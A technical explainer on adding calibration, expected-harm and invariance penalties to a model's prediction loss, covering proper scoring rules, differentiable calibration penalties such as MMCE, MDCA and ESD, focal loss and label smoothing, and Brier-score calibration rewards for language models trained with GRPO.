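# Adding calibration, harm and invariance terms to a prediction loss

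## What the combined objective contains

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a single quantity called the loss. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the correct diagnosis. Because the loss measures nothing else about the model, a model with a low loss may still be far too confident in its diagnoses of new patients. It may also make its few mistakes where they do the most damage, or it may have learned to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

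One remedy is to keep the ordinary training error, the prediction loss, and add penalties to it:

L = L_pred + λ_cal · L_cal + λ_harm · E[harm] + λ_inv · L_inv

L_pred is the prediction loss, L_cal measures misplaced confidence, E[harm] is the expected damage from the model's errors or outputs, and L_inv measures the model's reliance on patterns that hold in one setting but fail in another. Each λ is a non-negative weight that sets how much extra prediction loss training will accept to reduce the penalty by one unit. Researchers rarely use all four terms at once. In *ESD*, for instance, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) minimise only a prediction loss plus λ times a calibration term.

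We call the whole sum the combined objective. We avoid "composite loss" because it already has a technical meaning. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) uses it for a single loss on probabilities joined to a link function, which turns a model's raw output into a number between 0 and 1, and that definition includes no penalty terms.

### Prediction loss and proper scoring rules

Models that output probabilities are usually trained on cross-entropy, also called log-loss or negative log-likelihood. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and infinite if it gave zero. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that a few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average.

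The Brier score is a milder loss, equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. With several classes, the score sums the squared differences over the classes and ranges from 0 to 2. Brier defined it this way in 1950, but many authors now halve it. Both losses need only inputs with known outcomes.

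Both are also proper scoring rules: their expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q). If outcomes follow the distribution Q, no other forecast P has a lower expected penalty than Q itself, and the rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. For the Brier score the algebra is short. When an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

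q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when p = q. Some sensible-looking losses fail this test, such as the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. For an event with a true chance of 30%, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected distance of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% has one of 0.30, so training on that loss would teach a model to exaggerate.

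### Calibration and its measurement

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out true. Calibration applies to a long run of forecasts, not to a single one. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a probability between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them (53%), so Hallenbeck's probabilities were a little low in that range.

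Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. Sort the predictions into bins of similar stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, counting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Silva Filho and colleagues calculate the ECE for a toy set of 30 cases in five bins. In the worst bin, seven predictions averaged 77% but came true only 29% of the time, a gap of 0.48. The gaps in the other bins are smaller, and the ECE is 0.19. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually compute the ECE for the top answer alone, comparing the model's confidence in that answer with how often it is right. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that calibration on the top answer is a much weaker property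 than calibration of the full list of probabilities.

Calculating ECE requires many labelled cases, preferably ones the model has not trained on, and a choice of bins. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, consider the dependence on that choice the main problem with measures of this kind. A worse problem when training on ECE is that a forecaster can reduce it to zero by predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, for every case.

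The Brier score does not have this loophole, because calibration is only one part of it. Let c stand for the observed frequency among all cases that received the same forecast p. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first part measures calibration and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second, often called refinement loss, shrinks as the forecaster gets better at telling cases apart, and reaches zero only when all cases given the same forecast have the same outcome. It equals the uncertainty in the event, which is b(1 − b) for a base rate b, minus the variance of c, which is called resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same structure for every strictly proper score on a finite set of outcomes, so cross-entropy splits in the same way. Bröcker uses the terms reliability and resolution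 for what *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) calls miscalibration and discrimination.

### Three forecasters

Suppose a disease affects 30% of patients. Half of the patients have a true risk of 10% and the other half 50%. Forecaster A tells everyone 30%. Forecaster B tells each half its true risk. Forecaster C can also tell the halves apart but exaggerates the difference, telling the low-risk half 0% and the high-risk half 60%.

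| Forecaster | States | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 10% or 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | 0% or 60% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

C predicts better than A but is worse calibrated. Bröcker allows for this, since one forecaster's lack of reliability can weigh less than another's lack of resolution. A calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against stated probability, would not show A's fault, because A's single point is where it should be. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) therefore treats this kind of loss, where a forecast discards information that the inputs contained, as a separate component.

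Adding a calibration penalty makes the combined score Brier score + λ · ECE. A stays at 0.21 and B at 0.17, while C rises to 0.18 + 0.10λ. At λ = 0.3, the penalty on C's ECE of 0.10 cancels C's 0.03 Brier score advantage over A. Above 0.3, training to minimize this score would select A over C, even though A knows nothing about individual patients.

B, however, beats both at every λ. This holds beyond these particular numbers, because a strictly proper loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, and those are calibrated, so they also minimize the calibration penalty. A trade-off appears only when the model can't reach B, either because it is too simple to separate the two halves or because it was trained on too few patients to learn the true risks. With large networks, the cause is usually too little data. Yoon and colleagues plot the ECE of a network trained on cross-entropy, which falls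 towards zero on the training data while it rises on the test data.

The comparison depends on the choice of prediction loss and the choice of bins. Under cross-entropy, A scores 0.61 and B 0.51, but C scores infinity because it forecast 0% for a group of patients, one in ten of whom fell ill. Had C forecast 1% for them, its score would have been 0.59, again better than A's. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable, so one has to pick the score that suits the use. The bins affect ECE in a similar way. If all of C's forecasts go into one wide bin, they average 30%, which matches the base rate, so C's ECE drops to zero even though its forecasts haven't changed.

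### The harm term

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, object that ordinary losses measure an abstract distance between predicted and true values and ignore how mistakes affect people. Expected harm includes these effects by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and summing the results.

The ranking of the three forecasters depends on the severities. Suppose the forecast decides who gets treatment, an unnecessary treatment causes 1 unit of harm, and a missed case causes 4. The best rule for calibrated forecasts, which Silva Filho and colleagues give in general form, is to treat anyone whose stated risk exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Under A's forecasts, the rule treats everyone, at an average harm of 0.70 per patient. Under B's and C's, it treats only the high-risk half, at 0.45. If a missed case instead causes 19 units of harm, the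 threshold falls to 5%. The rule now treats everyone under both A's and B's forecasts, at 0.70, but still leaves the low-risk half untreated under C's, at 1.20. C goes from tying with B for the least harm to causing the most, although the forecasts, their Brier scores and their ECEs have not changed.

The harm term needs a judgement of how bad each outcome is, which the training labels do not contain. For a parole or loan decision, the outcomes are few and people can judge each one. For a surgical robot or a self-driving car, Varshney and Alemzadeh think it close to impossible even to list the outcomes, let alone to ask people how bad each one would be. Developers of language models face the same difficulty with free text. They often use a cost model, a second model trained to score how harmful an output is, and any errors in its scores carry over into the penalty.

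Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a stricter definition, which counts as harm only the damage that would not have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. In their example, half of all untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, so no loss based on outcomes alone can distinguish the two treatments. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for the first. Nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so calculating this harm requires a causal model of how the treatment works as well as records of who survived.

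### The invariance term

The table assumes that whatever B uses to tell the two halves apart will keep working. For example, B might rely on the make of scanner, because the hospital sends its sicker patients to the newer machine. In a second hospital that assigns patients to machines at random, the scanner is unrelated to risk. The best prediction B could make for every patient there is 30%, but it still predicts 10% for some and 50% for others, so its Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.25. A uses neither the scanner nor anything else to distinguish patients, and scores 0.21 in both hospitals.

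An invariance term penalises this kind of change. In its simplest form it measures how much the prediction loss differs between environments, where an environment is a group of training data from one source or condition, such as one hospital. The gap is 0.08 for B and zero for A, so only B is penalised. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, A and B tie at 0.21 on prediction loss, and any positive λ_inv puts A ahead. Other versions compare the model's behaviour on two variants of one input that differ only in something irrelevant. The data must therefore either record which environment each case belongs to or include matched variants. The environments must also differ in the respect that will later matter, so comparing two hospitals with the same scanner policy would have revealed nothing.

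Varshney and Alemzadeh expect that excluding features with no causal link to the outcome may reduce accuracy on data like the training data. In the first hospital, A does 0.04 worse than B. However, A now has a perfect score on two of the three penalties, even though its forecasts give no information about any individual.

### Losses and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act or answer and then scoring the result, and its objectives are written as rewards to maximise rather than losses to minimise. A reward is a loss multiplied by −1, so a penalty that is added to a loss is subtracted from a reward. Richens and colleagues have their agent maximise U − λh, utility minus weighted harm, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its reward as the outcome minus β times the harm rate. With the signs reversed, both are the combined objective with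 a prediction or outcome term and a harm term. The literature on scoring rules uses both conventions, so whether a higher score is better depends on the paper.

In practice, the usual reward for a language model on a question with a known answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike cross-entropy or the Brier score, this reward does not depend on stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same 0 as one given with 51%, so any pressure towards calibration has to come from another term.

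### Four views and three disagreements

Researchers who accept all of these goals still disagree about where to apply them. Some use the formula as it stands, adding the penalties, choosing the weights and minimising the sum. Others replace the weights with limits and minimise prediction loss among models whose miscalibration, harm or variation stays below a set level. A third group trains on prediction alone and relies on post-hoc correction, which changes the finished model's outputs or decision rule, for example by rescaling its probabilities or moving a treatment threshold. A fourth group trains on all the goals but keeps their training signals separate, for instance by computing the calibration term on data that the prediction loss never uses. Yoon and colleagues do this, although they still add the two terms together.

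They differ on three questions. One is whether training should account for harm at all. In the treatment example, the harms of each kind of error were used only to set the threshold, after the forecasts were complete, and a hospital that weighed those harms differently could have used the same forecasts with another threshold. This works when the decision is based on a calibrated probability from the model, but a model that writes free text has no single threshold to adjust.

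Improving calibration lowers accuracy if A and C are the only options, but not if B is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models are limited to A and C, and the answer may differ between image classifiers and language models.

The last question is whether a lower penalty means a safer model. A had an ECE of zero without using any information about individual patients, and C's ECE fell to zero when the bins were widened. Training will lower the penalty by whichever route is easiest, and only some routes make the model safer.

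## Adding a calibration penalty to a classifier's loss

### How cross-entropy produces overconfidence

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data it would produce calibrated probabilities without a calibration penalty. But a large network trained on a limited dataset can classify every training example correctly and still have a loss above zero, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when each correct answer has a probability of 100%. Training therefore keeps raising the network's confidence after it has stopped making mistakes on the training set.

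The easiest way to raise confidence is to enlarge the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose a network with two classes assigns 90% probability to its chosen answer on every image. Doubling its raw scores changes none of its answers but raises the 90% to 98.8%. On the training images, where every answer is right, the average loss falls from 0.105 to 0.012. On new images, of which it gets 90% right, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.45, because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.3 to 4.4. Accuracy on the new images stays at 90%, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.09.

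In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When they lowered the learning rate after 150 passes through the training data, the loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) on test images both began to rise. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase in loss came from the images the network got wrong. Stopping the training earlier was a poor remedy, because the version with the lowest ECE on validation data had a better test ECE but a significantly higher test error.

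A calibration penalty can curb a network's overconfidence only if there is a gap between confidence and accuracy on the data used to compute it. On training images that the network has memorised, both are close to 100%, so there is almost no gap to penalise. In 2021 Karandikar, Cain and colleagues proposed interleaved training in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, setting aside 10% of the training data for the penalty. Yoon and colleagues later adopted this separation of data.

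### Training on ECE itself

Training needs a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Two steps in computing ECE, the obvious penalty, interfere with this gradient: binning the predictions and measuring their accuracy. A small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin, but at the edge of a bin the prediction jumps to the next one. Accuracy is a count of right answers, and a small change in a parameter usually changes no answers. Karandikar and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods cannot train on the usual measures of calibration error.

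Expected calibration error (ECE) can be used as a penalty because the average confidence within a bin responds smoothly to the parameters, so the gradient can move it towards the bin's accuracy. Yoon and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Cross-entropy alone gave an ECE of 22.4%. Adding plain ECE as a penalty reduced it to 14.6% with batches of 512 images, to 18.1% with 256 and only to 21.0% with 128. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the baseline. They suspect that the estimate of ECE from a small batch is badly biased.

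The bias appears even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model is 70% confident in each of four predictions in a bin, the share it gets right can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so there is always a gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap averages 0.19, falling to about 0.04 with 100 predictions in the bin. The penalty is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it can increase it when the batch is small. The average absolute gap is smallest when confidence equals the median accuracy across batches, which is 75% for four predictions, so training would push the correct 70% upwards. With one prediction per bin, the penalty becomes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts.

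### Penalties designed for gradient training

In the formulas below, cᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer to example i, aᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the number of examples in the batch.

Maximum Mean Calibration Error (MMCE), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no bins and compares predictions in pairs:

MMCE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − cᵢ)(aⱼ − cⱼ) k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

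The kernel k measures how similar two confidences are. It is 1 when they are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The product for two overconfident mistakes at similar confidence is positive and raises the penalty, while a mistake and a correct answer at similar confidence partly offset each other. Suppose a batch has two predictions, both at 90% confidence, and one is wrong. The four products sum to 0.64, dividing by n² gives 0.16, and the square root is 0.4, which is the gap between 90% confidence and 50% accuracy.

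Correct answers usually far outnumber mistakes in training, so the mistakes can have little effect on the sum. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the weighted version, which averages within the correct and incorrect groups separately before combining them. Both versions require choosing a kernel width, which sets how close two confidences must be to count as similar.

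Liang and colleagues propose something much simpler, the difference between confidence and accuracy (DCA):

DCA = | average of aᵢ − average of cᵢ |

This is ECE with a single bin. The accuracy term still has no gradient, so training adjusts only the confidence, with accuracy as a fixed target. If cross-entropy keeps falling after accuracy levels off, average confidence rises above average accuracy and the penalty grows. Across four medical image datasets and four networks, mean ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.035 with the penalty, and mean accuracy rose slightly. ECE fell in 14 of the 16 combinations. Temperature scaling, the usual correction after training, gave a mean ECE of 0.043. However, Liang and colleagues trained each model only twice, and one network's accuracy on one set of mammograms dropped from 67.7% to 62.9%.

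With one bin, errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for forecaster C in one wide bin. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, extend the idea to every class in a multi-class version, MDCA:

MDCA = (1/K) Σₖ | average probability given to class k − share of class k in the batch |

K is the number of classes. The share of each class is fixed, so this penalty doesn't require counting correct predictions, and it covers all the probabilities instead of only the top one. Errors can still cancel, and over a large sample C's MDCA is also zero.

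MDCA often worked well in practice. Adding it to cross-entropy cut the ECE of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 4.3% to 1.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same network's ECE fell only from 12.5% to 9.9%. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of news posts sorted by topic, MDCA made ECE worse with all three prediction losses that Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried, in one case raising it from 3.5% to 17.3%. Since a badly calibrated model can have an MDCA of zero, the formula alone does not explain the successes. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe the penalty as a powerful regulariser, meaning something that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and this may account for most of its effect.

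### Soft bins

Karandikar and colleagues keep the bins of ECE but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. The share of a prediction with confidence c that goes to bin j, whose centre is ξⱼ, is

uⱼ(c) = exp(−(c − ξⱼ)²/T) / Σₘ exp(−(c − ξₘ)²/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the bins, so the shares add up to 1. T controls how far a prediction spreads across bins. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a prediction at the centre of one bin counts 64% as much in the next bin as in its own. With T = 0.0001, it counts for almost nothing in the next bin, so the bins are effectively hard again. Each bin's size, average confidence and accuracy use these shares as weights, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for ECE. As confidence changes, a prediction moves gradually from one bin to the next, so the gradient no longer vanishes or jumps.

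S-AvUC is a softened version of an older penalty, accuracy versus uncertainty. It sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether the model is certain, and penalises mistakes the model is certain about and correct answers it is uncertain about.

Their best-known result, an 82% reduction in ECE on CIFAR-100 for a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy, came from replacing cross-entropy with focal loss, a modified prediction loss, and adding S-AvUC rather than soft-binned ECE. A Wide-ResNet trained on cross-entropy had an ECE of 9.10% and an accuracy of 78.7%. Focal loss alone lowered ECE to 4.66%. Adding S-AvUC lowered it further to 1.57%, at 78.1% accuracy, while adding soft-binned ECE instead gave 2.30% at 78.6%. The change of prediction loss therefore accounted for more than half of the 82% reduction. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they kept cross-entropy, and S-AvUC reduced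 ECE from 3.81% to 2.26% while soft-binned ECE reduced it to 3.11%. They reported the runs with the best ECE among those within about 1% of the top accuracy, so the small loss of accuracy is partly a result of how they chose the runs.

### Expected squared difference

Soft bins add two settings to tune, the number of bins and T, on top of the weight λ. Yoon and colleagues designed their expected squared difference (ESD) to have no settings of its own. Choose a confidence level α, take all predictions at or below it, and compute

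d(α) = average over all n examples of (aᵢ − cᵢ), counting examples with cᵢ > α as zero

If the model is calibrated, d(α) is zero at every level, because correct answers and stated confidence accumulate at the same rate. ESD is the average of d(α)², with α taken from the model's own confidences. If c is the stated risk and a records whether the patient fell ill, ESD detects the miscalibration of forecaster C, whose stated risks of 0% and 60% should have been 10% and 50%. At α = 0%, only the low-risk half counts, and d is half of 10%, or 0.05. At α = 60%, the high-risk half counts too, and its error offsets the first, so d is zero. The average of the two squares is still 0.00125.

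Squaring an estimate from a small batch makes the result too large on average, because random errors in either direction add to the square. ESD subtracts an estimate of this excess, which makes it unbiased at any batch size. On CIFAR-10, ECE after training with ESD was 3.1% with batches of 512, 2.9% with 128 and 3.9% with 64. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a model must label as agreeing, contradicting or neither, ECE stayed between 1.0% and 1.1% at all four batch sizes tested.

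Yoon and colleagues also compared ESD with MMCE and soft-binned ECE, using interleaved training for all three and tuning the weight of each. The table gives the test ECE in percent, averaged over five runs. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ANLI is a harder version of SNLI.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy alone | With MMCE | With soft-binned ECE | With ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
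| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet100 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| SNLI | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ANLI | 35.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 28.8 |

All three penalties reduced calibration error on every dataset. ESD had the lowest average error on each, although its lead on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. It also lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points across these datasets. On ANLI, where the model was right less than half the time, a gap of almost 29 points between confidence and accuracy remained.

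Mukhoti and colleagues found much less benefit from MMCE. On CIFAR-10 it slightly raised the ECE of all four networks they tested, and on CIFAR-100 the largest improvement was from 17.5% to 15.3%. Their experiments predate interleaved training, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the data used to compute the penalty matters at least as much as the formula.

### Changing the prediction loss instead

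Two popular methods add no penalty and alter the prediction loss. Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of asking for 100% on the correct class and 0% on the others, it takes a small fraction α from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 91%. Predicting a higher probability than that increases the loss, so minimizing the loss no longer requires ever-larger raw scores.

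Focal loss keeps the target and changes how much each example counts. If p is the probability given to the correct class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. With γ = 3, an example on which the network already gives the correct class 90% contributes a gradient about 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy, so there is almost no pressure to go from 90% to 99%. An example at 10% contributes a gradient about 1.3 times as large. Mukhoti and colleagues show that focal loss is never lower than

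KL(q‖p̂) − γ · H(p̂)

KL(q‖p̂) measures how far the predicted distribution p̂ is from the target q, and H(p̂) is the entropy of p̂, which is high when probability is spread over many classes. Minimising focal loss therefore resembles minimising cross-entropy with a bonus for uncertainty, where γ corresponds to λ.

Mukhoti and colleagues used γ = 5 for examples where the model gave the correct class a probability below 20%, and γ = 3 for the rest. On the photographs in CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 17.5% to 4.5% with no loss of accuracy, while label smoothing cut it to 7.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ECE fell from 15.3% to 1.8%, while label smoothing barely changed it.

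However, neither method optimises for calibration. If one of two classes has a 90% chance of being the correct label for an input, a network with unlimited data would learn to assign that class a probability of 90% under cross-entropy, 86% under label smoothing with α = 0.1, and only about 65% under focal loss with γ = 3. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss is not proper in general, but point out that the correct probabilities do minimise it when each label is certain, as most classification datasets assume. Where focal loss helps, it does so by lowering confidence, which offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the two effects are not guaranteed to be the same size.

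On easier tasks, label smoothing and focal loss can make calibration worse. SVHN is a set of digits photographed on house fronts, and networks classify about 96% of them correctly, so a network trained toward roughly 90% confidence by label smoothing will be underconfident. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that label smoothing raised the ECE of a ResNet-56 on SVHN from 1.8% to 10.0%, and that a focal loss with a varying γ, following Mukhoti and colleagues, raised it to 13.2%. Mukhoti and colleagues also reported one such case, in which the ECE of a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative rose from 7.4% to 9.2%.

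A penalty on the gap between confidence and accuracy can raise or lower confidence, which makes it a good addition to focal loss. Karandikar and colleagues found that focal loss alone left their CIFAR-100 network underconfident and that both of their penalties corrected this. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 0.7% for focal loss with MDCA, compared with 2.3% for focal loss alone and 9.0% for cross-entropy with MDCA.

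### Do the penalties estimate calibration error?

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, object that many penalties do not measure the calibration error they are supposed to reduce. They want a penalty to be a consistent estimator, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the true calibration error as the number of predictions grows. They focus on object detection, where a model draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a confidence. TCD, an earlier penalty for detectors, takes the absolute difference between confidence and outcome for each box and averages these differences, so it can stay large for a perfectly calibrated detector no matter how much data there is.

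DCA and MDCA have the opposite fault, because they can be zero for a badly calibrated model however much data is used. ECE with a fixed set of bins, hard or soft, can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Yoon and colleagues prove, however, that the quantity ESD estimates is zero only for a calibrated model, and that their estimator is consistent and unbiased. This quantity is a squared difference, not ECE itself.

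The remedy of Popordanoska and colleagues is kernel density estimation. For each prediction, they estimate how often predictions at that confidence are correct by averaging the outcomes of the others, giving more weight to those with similar confidence:

CE = average over i of | Σⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) − cᵢ |, with j ≠ i

Here zⱼ is the correctness of prediction j, which for a detector can be how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. The formula has a gradient almost everywhere, and it approaches the true calibration error as the data grows and the kernel narrows.

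They took detectors that others had trained on COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, and trained them for three more passes with this penalty. The calibration error of RetinaNet, a widely used detector, fell from 21.9% to 9.7%, while its average precision, the standard measure of detection quality, fell from 30.8 to 30.1. Two other detectors improved by smaller amounts. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, TCD made calibration worse for both detectors they trained from scratch, while the kernel penalty improved it by the kernel measure. One of the two got worse, from 13.2% to 17.5%, by a binned measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The two measures can disagree because they define a correct box differently, but a model trained on one definition of calibration may be no better on another.

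A consistent estimate can also be inaccurate on small batches. When Popordanoska and colleagues tested the kernel estimate on artificial data with a known calibration error, it needed a few thousand predictions to be accurate, and the binned estimate did about as well with the same number. An image classifier's batch contains a few hundred. Because the kernel estimate compares every pair of predictions, a batch ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computation. Popordanoska and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling a subset of the boxes. Small batches may also improve calibration. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues got the best calibration from MDCA with batches of 64 or 128, and they attribute this to networks trained on small batches, which tend to generalise better.

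### Segmentation

Image segmentation largely avoids the shortage of predictions because the model labels every point of an image separately. A medical scan can contain millions of points, so Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, calculate a calibration penalty from a single scan.

A scan has enough predictions to change how the calibration bins are weighted. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of predictions, so obvious background points, which make up most of a scan, dominate it. If 98% of the points have no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the other 2%, along the edge of a tumour, have a gap of 30 percentage points, the ECE is only 0.006. The average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin the same weight. If those edge points occupy eight bins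 out of ten, the ACE is 0.24. In an ordinary classifier's batch, equal weighting would give bins with one or two predictions far too much influence.

Barfoot and colleagues tested the penalty on four public datasets of heart, abdominal, kidney and brain scans. Their baseline loss combined cross-entropy with a term based on the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one. They tried hard bins and soft bins, in which a prediction on the border between two bins counts half in each. Both versions significantly reduced calibration error. Soft bins reduced it more but often lowered the Dice score, which hard bins largely preserved. The improvement from hard bins agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found for plain ECE with large batches.

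Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report a similar gain on ordinary photographs. On PASCAL-VOC, a standard segmentation benchmark, the ECE was 7.8% with cross-entropy, 7.7% with focal loss and 4.7% with focal loss plus MDCA. The share of pixels labelled correctly was 94.8% with cross-entropy and 94.5% with focal loss plus MDCA.

Counting points overstates the evidence, because neighbouring points in a scan tend to be right or wrong together. If a model misplaces the edge of a tumour, thousands of points are wrong for the same reason. A million points from one patient can give a stable estimate of calibration on that scan, but they are much weaker evidence about the next patient than a million independent cases would be.

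## Rewarding calibrated confidence in language models

A calibration penalty can act directly on the probability an image classifier gives each label. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers has no equivalent probability for the answer as a whole. It does assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), but its reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, presented at ICLR 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the average probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence. This measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Their own method has the model write its confidence as a number and uses that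 number in calculating the reward.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

The usual reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, whatever confidence the model states.

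Most of the experiments below turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large network during training to judge the answers. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* that GRPO saves memory and computation by replacing this network with the comparison within the group.

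### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = r − (q − r)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score of the stated confidence, so this reward is a combined objective with the signs reversed and a weight of 1. The table applies the reward to an invented group of four answers to one question. The "relative" columns show each reward minus the group average, which GRPO uses when it does not divide by the standard deviation.

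| Answer | Confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Relative | RLCR reward | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right | 60% | 1 | +0.50 | 0.84 | +0.61 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.04 |

The right-or-wrong reward counts both mistakes equally, while RLCR counts the confident mistake about three times as much as the hesitant one. If all four answers had been wrong, the right-or-wrong rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing from the question, but RLCR would still have favoured lower confidence. Damani and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation because they think this may help the model learn from its most badly miscalibrated answers.

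The algebra for the Brier score gives the expected reward of an answer that is right with probability p:

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p)

Only the middle term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = p, so the model does best to report an answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This is about 0.06 for an answer with a 25% chance of being right, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance. The expected reward is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be right, so the calibration term gives the model no reason to choose a less likely one. Here p means the chance given everything the model can work out, since the answer itself is already either right or wrong.

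RLCR still gives the model a reason to guess, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing on average. But the model should now state 5% confidence in that guess. Removing the incentive to guess requires both a penalty for wrong answers and an option to abstain. Because RLCR uses the Brier score, the model cannot collect the full reward by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as it could if the reward used expected calibration error (ECE).

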